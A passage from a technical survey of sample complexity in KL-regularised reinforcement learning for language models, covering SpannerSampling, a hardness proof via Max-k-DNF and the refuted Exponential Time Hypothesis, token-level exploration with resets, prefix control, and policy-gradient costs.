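Related lower bounds suggest that the 1/(βε) rate is hard to improve. Ji and colleagues show that a learner choosing among K responses with no shared features needs at least about K/(βε) scores when ε is small enough. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) studies finite decision problems with many steps, in which the learner knows the rewards but must learn what each action leads to. The best possible rate for these problems is 1/(ε · max{ε, β}), which equals 1/(βε) when ε is below β and 1/ε² when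 it is above. In Liu's simulations with n samples, the shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√n at first and then to 1/n, matching the theory.

SpannerSampling is computationally efficient, but it does not get the 1/ε² rate for large ε, so its label guarantee is worse than XPO's when the penalty is weak and the target is loose. With β = 0.01, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, its bound is 10,000 · d² labels, compared with 100 · d² for XPO.

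### Orders of magnitude

Take d = 100, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C_cov = 100, and ignore constants and logarithms. The theorem then gives a million labels and 10^16 samples. The settings in the proof show where the samples go:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the spanner | d²R_max²/β² | 10^6 |
| Rounds in the second phase, T_exp | d²R_max²/(βε) | 10^6 |
| Prompts in the first phase, T_prompt | (R_max²/β²) · T_exp | 10^8 |
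| Pairs drawn per prompt, T_span | C_cov · T_exp | 10^8 |
| Samples in the first phase | T_prompt · T_span | 10^16 |
| Samples in the second phase | C_cov · T_exp | 10^8 |

Almost all the sampling happens in the first phase. At a million responses a second, it would take about 317 years.

A good part of that number comes from the theorem using a larger T_span than its proof needs. In the proof, T_span affects the shortfall only through a term of about (R_max²/β) · C_cov/T_span, which already falls to ε when T_span is 10^4. Foster and colleagues use a value d² times larger, which simplifies the final formula. The smaller value would reduce the total to 10^12 samples, or about 12 days at the same speed.

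The total falls further if the learner skips the second phase, which it can nearly do here because ε equals β. The three-part bound above implies that 10^7 prompts with 1,000 pairs each would then be enough, which is 10^10 samples and would take under three hours. Foster and colleagues leave open how much the polynomial factors in T_comp can be improved, and these calculations suggest there is a lot of room.

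The bound of a million pairs on the size of the spanner leaves out logarithmic factors. Including them, with the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, raises the bound to about 500 million pairs. The actual spanner could be much smaller, since this is a worst-case bound.

A million human labels would also cost $0.5 million to $1 million at the prices in *Balancing the Budget*. The theorem gives no reason to expect SpannerSampling to need fewer labels than online DPO here. The lower bound for online DPO is only about 100 labels when C_cov is 100, though online DPO might need far more with 100 features.

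The advantage appears when β is small and coverage is very poor. With β = ε = 0.03 and C_cov = 10^9, SpannerSampling needs about 10^7 labels, while online DPO can need on the order of 10^9. But the theorem's bound on samples is about 10^26. The theorem proves that a polynomial-time learner can handle poor coverage with more samples instead of more labels, but it does not provide a practical algorithm.

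### Setting C_cov in advance

The learner needs a value for C_cov before it starts, because both T_span and M depend on it. If the value is too low, the first phase may miss responses that matter, and the rejection sampler may no longer follow the truncated policy. If it is too high, the learner draws more samples than necessary, in proportion to the overestimate.

The developer usually won't know C_cov, because it depends on the optimal policy. The cap exp(R_max/β) is always a safe choice, but with β = 0.1 it is about 220 times the true value in the example. C_cov is a maximum over prompts, so a single very hard prompt can increase the number of samples needed for every prompt.

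### The cost of every answer

The policy that SpannerSampling returns is a procedure that runs the rejection sampler again for each new prompt. Each answer takes C_cov base-model samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, whereas most alignment methods produce a model that answers as quickly as the original.

Those constants are large. If C_cov = 100, the threshold M is about 5,900. Under the proof's settings for a million rounds, the sampler draws about 360,000 responses to estimate Z and then about 5,900 more, on average, before it accepts one. It can't reuse this estimate for another prompt, because Z depends on the prompt and the anchor. If the learner knew Z and the exact probability ratios, about 100 draws would be enough.

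The cost is also sensitive to the length of the answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that the running time of rejection sampling on whole answers depends mainly on coverage, which can grow exponentially with the number of tokens. Higher accuracy adds only a logarithmic factor. If the optimal policy is twice as likely as the base model to make the right choice at each of 30 independent steps, the ratio for the whole answer is 2^30, or about a billion. (The algorithm in "Returning to partial answers: exploration token by token" avoids this growth under a further assumption.)

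A developer could instead train a policy to imitate the sampler's answers. Foster and colleagues show that this is efficient for linear softmax policies, but sampling from the new policy would still require either the strong oracle or more rejection sampling. An ordinary network trained the same way would answer at normal speed, but the theorem does not cover how well it would imitate the sampler.

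### Features beyond the linear case

Both phases rely on fixed features and linear rewards. The spanner test measures uncertainty through Σ, and the limit on labels comes from the number of dimensions. Foster and colleagues expect a fairly straightforward extension to policy classes with a bounded *eluder dimension*, which measures how many times a learner can mispredict a new input after fitting all the earlier ones. They are less sure about extending it to realistic classes, such as the transformers used in current language models.

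They do expect the basic principle of drawing samples to find representative responses to apply more widely, although this would require a different kind of spanner. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea in practice (see "Exploration tested on language models").

### Preferences instead of scores

To learn from comparisons, SpannerSampling only has to fit θ with the logistic loss instead of least squares. This brings back the factor of exp(R_max) in the number of labels. The factor is about 22,000 when R_max = 10.

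In every round of its second phase, SpannerSampling compares a response with an anchor from the base model. Chen and colleagues warn against this because a much better response beats the anchor almost every time. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential factor by improving its sampler between stages. But Foster and colleagues prove SpannerSampling's guarantee only for anchors that come from the base model or stay fixed, so an improving anchor would need a new analysis.

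## Why changing the training loss is not enough

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no choice of training loss lets a learner both use few labels and run quickly if it scores only responses sampled from its trained policies. Most developers would still rather change the loss, as XPO does, and sample from the trained model as usual, since SpannerSampling needs a filter and a rejection sampler around the model.

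### Proper exploration

An algorithm uses *proper exploration* if it draws every response it scores from a policy in the class it is training, here a linear softmax policy π_θ with an allowed θ. It may choose a new θ for every response, by any method.

If a learner picks its next policy by minimising a loss L(π) over the policy class, the result is always in that class, even if the loss includes exploration bonuses, uncertainty estimates or anything else computed from past data. If the learner then scores every response sampled from that policy, its exploration is proper. Online DPO, XPO, VPO and SELM all work this way. Scoring every response sampled from the base model is also proper, since the base model is π_θ with θ = 0.

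SpannerSampling is *improper* because it scores only the pairs that pass its filter, and the distribution of responses in those pairs may not match π_θ for any θ. Its truncated policies also lie outside the class of policies π_θ. Foster and colleagues describe this as exploration at inference time, because the extra computation goes into generating and selecting responses. They call changes to the loss training-time interventions.

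### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles. Rewards have a range of 1, and each of the d parameters lies between −1 and 1. Under these conditions, no proper algorithm can have all of the following:

- T_data polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ;
- T_comp polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ;
- a running time polynomial in the same quantities as T_comp.

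This holds even with the strong oracle. SpannerSampling satisfies all three conditions, because C_cov is at most exp(1/β) when R_max = 1.

The theorem allows many samples but limits the number of labels. Without that limit, a proper learner could solve the problems used in the proof by scoring draws from the base model, with the number of draws being about exp(1/β) times a polynomial factor.

### A logic puzzle as an alignment problem

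The proof starts from a problem called Max-k-DNF. There are d variables, each either + or −, and m clauses. Each clause requires specific values for up to k variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause only if it meets every requirement. The task is to find the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

Take three variables and four clauses with k = 2:

1. x₁ = + and x₂ = +
2. x₂ = + and x₃ = −
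3. x₁ = + and x₃ = −
4. x₁ = − and x₃ = +

Clauses 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no assignment satisfies all four. The best one, (+, +, −), satisfies the first three.

Foster and colleagues turn such a formula into an alignment problem with a single prompt. Each clause becomes a response with one feature per variable. The feature is ±1/k if the variable appears in the clause, with the sign giving the required value, and 0 otherwise. For example, clause 1 has features (½, ½, 0) and clause 4 has (−½, 0, ½). A null response has reward 0 and all-zero features. The base model produces each clause response with probability exp(−1/β)/m and the null response otherwise.

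The hidden parameter θ★ is the best assignment, (1, 1, −1) in the example. The first three responses then have reward 1 and the fourth has reward −1. (A small change to the features brings all rewards into the range from 0 to 1.)

If the signs of θ satisfy a clause and every entry is ±1, the clause's score is exactly 1. The policy multiplies its base probability by exp(1/β), which cancels the factor exp(−1/β) and leaves a weight of 1/m. If θ violates even one requirement, the score is at most (k−1)/k, and the weight is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(βk)). For small β, the clause then almost disappears. With β = 0.1, the example gives:

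| θ | Clauses satisfied | Chance of a non-null response |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the base model | – | 0.0045% |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0.0034% |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | 20% |
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 43% |

In general, the probability of a non-null response under π_θ is at most twice the share of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy, plus 2·exp(−1/(βk)). A proper learner therefore gets frequent informative responses only if it has already found a θ whose signs satisfy many clauses.

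With four clauses that is easy, since six of the eight assignments satisfy at least one. But if each clause has 20 requirements, a random assignment satisfies about one clause in a million. If the best assignment satisfies one in a thousand, it may be very hard to find one that satisfies close to that many.

### Turning a learner into a puzzle solver

Foster and colleagues show how a fast proper learner that needs few labels, if one existed, could be used to solve the puzzle. Given the formula, a computer can calculate every feature and every policy π_θ, so it can simulate the sampling oracle. It can't compute the rewards, because they depend on the unknown best assignment, so it reports a reward of 0 for every response. This is correct for the null response but may be wrong for the others.

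When the learner finishes, the solver looks at every θ it used for scoring and its final policy. It picks the one most likely to give a non-null response and counts the clauses that the signs of that θ satisfy. Let v be the share of clauses that the best assignment satisfies. There are two cases.

Suppose every scored policy gave a non-null response with probability at most 1/(4·T_data). Then, with probability at least 3/4, every scored response was null and every reported reward was correct. In that case the learner's guarantee applies, so its final policy is probably close to optimal. A policy that close to optimal must give non-null responses nearly as often as the optimal one, and the signs of its θ satisfy a share of at least v/16.

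If some policy did exceed that probability, the false rewards may have misled the learner, and its final policy may be useless. But the θ of the policy that exceeded the probability already satisfies more than a v/(16·T_data) share.

The solver can therefore tell a formula in which some assignment satisfies a share v of the clauses from one in which every assignment satisfies at most v/(16·T_data). This step requires proper exploration, because a policy from outside the class could produce clause responses without having a θ from which to read an assignment. It also requires few labels, because if T_data were as large as exp(1/β), the gap between the two kinds of formula would be too wide for the answer to be useful.

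The remaining step is to show that the two kinds are hard to tell apart when T_data is polynomial. Foster and colleagues start from a 2016 theorem by Siu On Chan about a related puzzle and convert it into Max-k-DNF. They then widen the gap by replacing the clauses with all combinations of t old ones, which raises an assignment's share of satisfied clauses to the power t. In the example with t = 2, the best assignment satisfies 9 of the 16 combined clauses. With t = 3, shares of 1/10 and 1/1,000 become 1/1,000 and one in a billion. When t is about log d, the larger share is about 1/d and the smaller is at most 1/d^c, where c can be any constant, so the gap can exceed any polynomial T_data.

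Unlike the hidden-answer lower bound, this result holds even if the oracle returns log-probabilities. The solver can compute them from the formula, so giving them to the learner would not make the simulation harder. The obstacle here is computational, because the formula determines the best assignment but nobody knows how to find it quickly.

### The hypothesis is now false

The chain of reductions begins with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The randomised version extends this to algorithms that use random numbers.

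Both versions are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms, which run in time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. An internal Claude model found one of them without human input, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the result has been formalised in Lean. The algorithms are deterministic, but a deterministic algorithm is just a randomised one that ignores its random numbers, so they refute both versions. A simpler refutation followed within a month, as Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

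The new algorithms have no practical use. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) calculates that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment unless the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. According to *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider), the faster version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

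A theorem that assumes a false hypothesis proves nothing about proper algorithms, but the reduction needs only the much weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT much faster than the new ones do. The reduction sets 1/β to about log³ d, so a learner with running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β) would run in time 2^O(log³ d). Since d is at most polynomial in the size of the original 3-SAT formula, this learner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(log³ n). With a million variables, and ignoring constants, the exponent is about 700,000 for the new algorithms and under 3,000 for the one based on the learner.

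Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. In one equivalent form, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this, but a fast proper learner with few labels would contradict the randomised version. Even if that hypothesis also fails, the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 holds as long as no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in *quasipolynomial* time, which is 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. Brunner and colleagues suggest a similar fallback assumption for deterministic algorithms.

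Theorem 4.1 needs only a weak assumption because it rules out only polynomial running times. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) uses the randomised hypothesis to derive an exponential lower bound, and a bound that strong needs an assumption closer to the original hypothesis. The hidden-answer lower bound needs no such assumption because it counts queries. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that results that don't rely on such assumptions have become more valuable since the refutations.

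### XPO and SpannerSampling on the same puzzle

The theorem shows that XPO cannot be implemented efficiently for linear softmax policies in the worst case, which answers a question Xie and colleagues had left open. The four-clause formula illustrates the difficulty. As in the two-response example, the first pair is almost certainly uninformative, so the exploration term alone determines θ. Here the null response is least likely at (1, 1, −1), the best assignment. With this θ, XPO would get a non-null response 43% of the time, but finding it requires solving the puzzle.

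SpannerSampling infers the solution from the labeller's scores instead. With β = 0.1, it draws about 22,000 responses from the base model for each non-null one, and its filter discards pairs of null responses without scoring them. Suppose scores have no noise, and it finds clause 1 and gets a score of 1. The score is (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, and neither parameter can exceed 1, so both must equal 1. A score of 1 for clause 2 then gives θ₃ = −1, so two informative responses are enough to find the best assignment.

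The restriction applies only to exploration. A proper learner gains nothing by returning a more complicated final policy, because imitation can turn any such policy into a linear softmax one with no further labels. An algorithm can also explore improperly and still return a policy in the class. However, the running time of Foster and colleagues' conversion grows polynomially with the number of possible responses, which is acceptable when the responses are the clauses of a formula but not when they are all possible texts.

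### How far the result reaches

The features in the proof encode a puzzle designed to be hard, and nothing suggests that a language model's features resemble them. On easier puzzles, gradient methods can do well. In the example, the slope of XPO's exploration term at the base model points in the direction (½, 1, −½), which has the same signs as the best assignment, so a learner that computes the slope exactly and takes a large step would solve the puzzle immediately. Each coordinate of the slope is in effect a vote among the clauses that mention that variable. Hard formulas can be built so that the votes cancel, but typical training problems may be closer to the easy case. The theorem does not rule out XPO working well on most of them.

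The proof also requires a very small β. With 4,000 features and the proof's unspecified constants set to 1, β would be about 0.0013 and exp(1/β) about 10^330. No algorithm could draw that many samples, so SpannerSampling would be useless there too. When β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is only about 22,000, and drawing that many responses may be easier than any more sophisticated search. The theorem separates the two approaches as problems grow, but it does not show which is faster on problems of realistic size.

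A more constructive objection is that "proper" depends on the policy class. In the example, a policy that wrote each of the four clauses equally often would be ideal for exploration. No linear softmax policy comes close, because clauses 3 and 4 have opposite features and any θ that raises one lowers the other. But if the developer adds a feature equal to 1 for every clause response and 0 for the null response, setting its parameter to 1 and the others to 0 gives a policy that writes a clause half the time and chooses each of the four equally often. This policy is easy to find, and exploring with it is proper in the larger class. A neural network with all its layers trainable might also be able to represent such policies, so the theorem does not directly apply to ordinary finetuning.

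Foster and colleagues leave open whether training could produce policies better suited to exploration, perhaps by replacing the KL penalty with another regulariser. SpannerSampling truncates its policies, a fairly simple change that already helps in the linear case. Foster and colleagues ask whether truncation reflects a more general principle that would also work for nonlinear models.

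## Returning to partial answers: exploration token by token

All the algorithms so far draw complete responses. If a task has only one good long answer, the learner must wait for the base model to write all of it in a single attempt. But a language model writes one token at a time, and it can resume from any *prefix*, meaning the beginning of a response. Foster and colleagues show that using this ability can replace the coverage coefficient with a token-level version that may be exponentially smaller, but they need a stronger assumption about the optimal policy.

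### Coverage for one token

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the coverage ratio is also a product, with one factor per token. Suppose responses have H = 50 tokens, with two possible tokens at each step, and the base model chooses between them at random. One response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. With β = 0.02, the optimal policy writes the rewarded response almost every time. At each step it is about twice as likely as the base model to pick the right token, so the ratio for the whole response is about 2^50, or 10^15.

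*Token-level coverage* looks at one step at a time:

C_cond = the largest value, over all prompts, prefixes and next tokens, of π★(token | prompt, prefix) / π_ref(token | prompt, prefix)

In this example, C_cond is 2 and C_cov is about 10^15.

A gap this large needs a very light KL penalty. C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β) for answers of any length, so it can reach 2^50 only if R_max/β is at least 35.

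Token-level coverage can also be the larger of the two, because its maximum includes prefixes that the optimal policy almost never generates. Suppose the first token leads to one of two branches with equal probability. Every answer in the first branch has reward 1. In the second, only one next token in a million leads to that reward. With β = 0.1, C_cov is about 2, because the optimal policy almost always takes the first branch. But C_cond is about 21,600, because in the second branch the optimal policy raises the probability of the rewarded token by that factor.

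### The value of a prefix

To choose tokens well one at a time, a learner needs to know how promising each prefix is. Define the value of a prefix as the highest regularised reward that any policy can achieve by continuing from it:

V(prefix) = β log(average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations)

The optimal policy then chooses the next token a with probability

π★(a | prefix) ∝ π_ref(a | prefix) · exp(V(prefix + a)/β)

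In the 50-token example, any prefix that contains a mistake has a value of 0. The correct first token alone has a value of 0.32, and the correct first 49 tokens have a value of 0.986. A learner with access to these values could generate the good string with about two draws per token, or about 100 in total.

The learner has to estimate the values, and for this Foster and colleagues assume *autoregressive realizability*. "Autoregressive" describes a model that generates each token from the ones before it. The assumption is that the optimal policy is a linear softmax policy at every step:

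π★(a | prefix) ∝ π_ref(a | prefix) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(prefix, a)⟩/β)

Here h is the token's position, and each position has its own d parameters. Equivalently, the difference in value between two next tokens is always a weighted sum of the differences in their features.

### Why linear rewards are not enough

For whole answers, a linear reward guarantees that the optimal policy is linear softmax. Foster and colleagues give a two-token example in which this guarantee does not hold at the level of tokens.

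Each token is A or B, the base model chooses at random, and β = 1. The answer BA has reward log 30, or about 3.4, and the other three answers have reward 0. (The original example adds the same constant to every reward, which has no effect.) The optimal policy gives BA a weight of 30 and each of the others a weight of 1, so it writes BA with probability 30/33, or about 91%.

Now suppose that A and B have identical features in the first position, and only the features of the second position distinguish BA from the other responses. The reward is still linear in the features. But no choice of θ₁ can make B more likely than A as the first token, so an autoregressive linear softmax policy generates BA at most half the time.

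Adding one feature that distinguishes A from B in the first position, with a parameter of about 2.7, would solve the problem here. In a long answer, though, the early features would have to summarise the rewards of every possible continuation. The value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which need not be linear even when the reward is. Foster and colleagues still consider the assumption fairly minimal, since it only requires the optimal policy to have the same form as the policies the learner is training.

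### How MTSS works

SpannerSampling labels only informative responses, and MultiTurnSpannerSampling (MTSS) extends this idea to individual tokens. For each position, MTSS stores a set of informative prefixes, each paired with a next token. Every round has a backward pass and a forward pass.

The backward pass estimates values, starting with the last token and ending with the first. At each position, the learner:

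1. resumes from each stored prefix, adds the stored token and finishes the answer using the policies it has just fitted for later positions;
2. does the same with a fixed *anchor* token in place of the stored one;
3. requests scores for both answers and subtracts the KL charges for the tokens it generated along the way;
4. fits θ_h by least squares to the differences between the two results.

The new policy for that position ignores predictions for uncertain tokens and uses rejection sampling, as in SpannerSampling, but for one token at a time.

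The forward pass looks for gaps in the data without using labels. For each position, the learner resumes from the prefixes it stored at earlier positions and runs its current policy up to that position. It also draws extra next tokens from the base model. It then stores the prefix and token with the most uncertain features, along with the same prefix followed by the anchor token. MTSS returns the policy from a round in which this search found nothing very uncertain at any position.

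The 50-token example shows how the two passes work together when each position has one feature, equal to 1 if the text so far matches the good string and 0 otherwise. The two possible first tokens have different features, so the learner stores both. When it resumes from the right one, the next token is also right about half the time, and the learner stores the longer prefix. The longest stored prefix of the good string therefore grows by at least about one token per round. Once the learner has the whole string, a score of 1 reveals the value of the last token, and the backward pass carries this information to the earlier positions.

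Token-by-token exploration relies heavily on the features, which distinguish a good beginning from a bad one before any answer has received a reward. If the features were all 0 until the last token, the optimal policy would no longer belong to the class, and the learner would again have to wait for a one-in-10^15 draw.

### Errors, resets and linear Q*

The estimate for each position relies on the policies for all later positions, so errors could build up. If each step only doubled the error from the step after it, an error in the last token would grow by a factor of 10^15 by the first.

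The KL penalty keeps errors from compounding as they pass from later positions to earlier ones. When a learner misjudges values by a small amount e, its policy falls short of the best regularised reward by only about e²/β. With β = 0.02, an error of 0.002 at one position therefore adds only about 0.0002 to the error at the position before it. The guarantee requires a target accuracy ε of at most β²/4.

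MTSS also depends on *resets*, which return the learner to an earlier state and let it continue from there. With a language model, the learner can do this just by feeding the prompt and the prefix back in, whereas a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the moment before the drop.

Resets matter in reinforcement learning more generally. Many researchers have studied problems in which the function Q★, which gives the best total reward achievable after each action in each state, is linear in known features. According to Foster and colleagues, earlier work had shown that when the best action in each state also beats the others by a fixed gap, such problems are tractable with resets but intractable for a learner that must start every attempt from the beginning. In their own result, the KL penalty replaces the gap assumption. MTSS works for any sequential decision problem with resets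 in which the regularised version of Q★ is linear, even if actions have random consequences.

### What MTSS costs

The number of labels is polynomial in d, H, 1/β, 1/ε and the maximum length B of the parameter vectors. The number of sampling queries is polynomial in the number of labels and C_cond. Neither depends on the size of the vocabulary, so each "token" can be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. These bounds are consistent with the whole-answer lower bound because the oracle in that result returns only complete responses.

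The polynomial bound is very large. The settings in the proof imply about d⁴H⁹B⁴/ε scored answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 100, H = 50, B = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0025, that is nearly 10^26. For the same values, SpannerSampling's bound on whole answers with linear rewards is about 10^11 labels. Foster and colleagues describe MTSS as a proof of concept and expect that further work could tighten the bound. MTSS also needs to look up the features of the anchor token after any prefix it reaches, which the weak oracle does not allow, although they outline a way to avoid these lookups.

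### Changing only the access to the model

MTSS combines resets with features, rewards and value estimates, so its guarantee doesn't show how much the resets contribute. Rege varies only how the learner may query the model. He distinguishes *prefix control*, the freedom to choose the prefix for a query, from *prefix observation*, which is what the learner sees at that prefix.

Without prefix control, every query starts a new response from the prompt. The learner then gains nothing until a response happens to pass through an informative prefix, even if the learner sees the full next-token distribution at every step (see the earlier discussion of log-probabilities). The same limit applies to interfaces that return the text alone or with log-probabilities, because they provide no more information than the full distributions.

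His *hidden-path* example shows how much this can matter. It uses one secret string of H tokens. As long as a response has followed the string so far, the model gives the string's next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, the model samples uniformly at random, which gives no further information about the string.

Take two possible tokens, a probability of 0.75 for the right one, and H = 50. Suppose the learner already knows that the secret is one of two strings that differ only in the last token. To tell them apart, it needs a response that gets the first 49 tokens right, which happens with probability 0.75^49, or about one in 1.3 million. Rege's bound is that a success rate of two thirds takes at least

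1/(3 × 0.75^49) ≈ 440,000

fresh responses.

With prefix control, the learner can find the whole string from scratch. It samples the first token repeatedly, keeps the more common result, samples the second token after that prefix, and so on. For a 95% chance of getting all 50 right, Rege's formula gives 8 · ln(50/0.05) samples per position, which rounds up to 56, or 2,800 in total. Each sample is one token, so the method uses 2,800 tokens, compared with 22 million in 440,000 complete responses. If the string is twice as long, the lower bound rises to about 780 billion responses, while the prefix method needs 6,100 samples.

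The learner needs only limited control. It revisits prefixes it has already queried or extends them by one token, but never jumps to an arbitrary point in a long text.

However, the example has a weakness. The right token is always the most likely one on the secret path, so *greedy decoding*, which picks the most likely token at every step, would reveal the whole string in one response. Many interfaces offer greedy decoding through a temperature setting. Rege's lower bound excludes it by requiring every fresh response to be sampled from the model's own probabilities.

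### A branching example

Greedy decoding fails on Rege's other construction, in which the informative prefixes form a tree. One token, the leader, is the most likely next token after every prefix. After an informative prefix, a second token is twice as likely as each of the remaining ones, and adding either it or the leader continues along the tree.

With six possible tokens, the probabilities after an informative prefix are 0.4 for the leader, 0.2 for the hidden token and 0.1 for each of the other four. Outside the tree, they are 0.44 for the leader and 0.11 for each of the others. A learner that sees only the most likely token gets the same reply to every query, so it learns nothing about the tree even with full prefix control.

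When a learner can choose the prefix, what it observes matters a great deal. If it sees the full distribution, one query at each informative prefix is enough to find the hidden token, so a tree of depth 5, which has 31 such prefixes, takes 31 queries. A learner that sees only sampled tokens can also recover the tree, but Rege's bound for 95% success is about 69,000 samples.

Rege calls this recovery efficient, which is true relative to the size of the tree. But every informative prefix has two continuations, so a tree of depth H has 2^H − 1 informative prefixes. At depth 50, the recovery takes about 10^15 queries, while following a single branch would take only 50.

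### The same gap in KL-regularised training

The hidden-path result is about identifying a model, and Rege extends it to training with a KL-regularised reward. One hard prompt has a single rewarded answer, which consists of D known tokens, L unknown tokens and a final token with two possible values. The base model makes the right token slightly more likely than the others at each step except the last, where its distribution is uniform.

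With prefix control, the learner walks through the known part, finds the unknown part by repeated sampling and then requests one score to determine the last token. It can then write down the optimal policy exactly. Without prefix control, Rege bounds the probability of getting close to the optimum on the worst such problem by

q_g · p^D + q_r/N + 4/(N − q_r)

where q_g is the number of fresh responses, q_r the number of reward queries, p the base model's probability for each right token, and N the number of possible rewarded answers. The first term is the chance that some response gets through the known part, the second is the chance of hitting the answer while requesting scores, and the third covers a lucky guess at the end.

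With two possible tokens, p = 0.75, D = 39 and L = 10, answers again have 50 tokens and N is 2,048. With one reward query, a success rate of two thirds requires about 50,000 fresh responses. Prefix control gives a 95% chance of success with 480 single-token samples and one reward query.

This example connects the two lines of work. Rege sets the reward so that the optimal policy produces the right answer about 80% of the time. The coverage coefficient is then about 2.1 million, but token-level coverage is only about 2.

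Labels can also make up for the missing control. The learner may request a score for any answer it chooses, so it could go through all 2,048 candidates. With a longer unknown part this stops being practical, and Rege shows that for any fixed number of reward queries, the number of fresh responses must grow exponentially with H. (Greedy decoding would again avoid the problem, since it reveals everything except the last token.)

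### Which interfaces allow prefix control

Anyone with a model's weights, including developers who train their own models, has prefix control, because an ordinary forward pass gives the next-token probabilities after any text. Rege also counts *teacher forcing*, in which the learner supplies a complete text and reads its probability. With exact scores, 100 such queries recover the 50-token hidden path.

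Some hosted models accept a *prefill*, a partial answer for the model to continue. Interfaces that return only generated text, with or without log-probabilities, provide no such control. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefills. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* explains that the reply continues from the end of the supplied text, but that prefilling does not work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

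Anthropic dropped support for prefill in Claude 4.6 and later models, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, who used Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks, reports an error message to the same effect. Users can still paste a partial answer into the prompt and ask the model to continue it, but this changes the prompt and may change the next-token probabilities.

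### How closely reasoning resembles a hidden path

The constructions have a single rewarded string, while a mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, and this greatly affects coverage. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, which is at most one divided by the base model's total probability of being correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time therefore has a coverage coefficient of at most 10 on it, even if each solution has a probability of one in 10^15. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes the related point that when only the final answer matters, Best-of-N needs the model to cover the right answer but not any particular line of reasoning.

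Real models can also recover from mistakes, whereas on a hidden path a response cannot succeed after a wrong token. *Re^2* (2026) trains a model to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and start again within the same response. Its training method, prefix control, cuts each sampled response at a random point within the first 80% and generates several continuations from there.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a mistake lowers the chance of success. Its method, SRPO, takes a failed attempt, asks the model to find its first mistake, and samples several new continuations from just before that point. Training then updates the model only on the new text. Continuations from prefixes without an error reached the right answer nearly twice as often as those from prefixes with one. An early mistake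 therefore makes success less likely, but the effect is far smaller than in Rege's examples, where it removes all chance of reward.

The gains from resets were correspondingly modest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SRPO learned two to three times faster than GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of complete answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It also learned two to three times faster than a version of SRPO that reset to a random step, so choosing the right step accounted for much of the benefit.

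Samanta and colleagues' theory helps explain this. Let p be the probability that a state the policy visits leaves substantial room for improvement. A learner that can recognise such states needs only p² times as many test continuations as one that can't, or a hundredth as many if p is 0.1. Samanta and colleagues reset to the start of a complete reasoning step because they consider single tokens too fine a unit when the only reward comes at the end. MTSS also allows steps of this size, but C_cond then becomes the ratio for a whole step, which is usually larger than the ratio for one token.

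## REINFORCE, PPO and reference resets: the cost in gradient steps

T_comp counts samples, and most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner then minimises its loss completely. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps. Huang and colleagues count these steps separately and show that training can require exponentially many steps even if the base model often gives the best response and every gradient is exact.

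Their result concerns *policy-gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO. The simplest member, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In each step it updates the parameters by

θ ← θ + α · average of [r(x,y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

Here α is the learning rate, the average is over prompts and over responses from the current policy, and ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. Huang and colleagues measure success by average reward alone, so in this section ε is the shortfall from the highest possible reward, and the KL penalty is used only to help training.

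### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a policy π by its *response coverage*:

C_π = average over prompts of 1/π(optimal responses | x)

Unlike the coverage coefficient C_cov, response coverage does not depend on β, averages over prompts instead of taking the worst one, and applies to any policy, so it can change during training. For a single prompt, C_cov is at most the base model's response coverage, and it approaches that value as β goes to 0.

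The average is still sensitive to hard prompts. If, for 1% of prompts, the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, its response coverage is at least 10,000, however easy the rest are.

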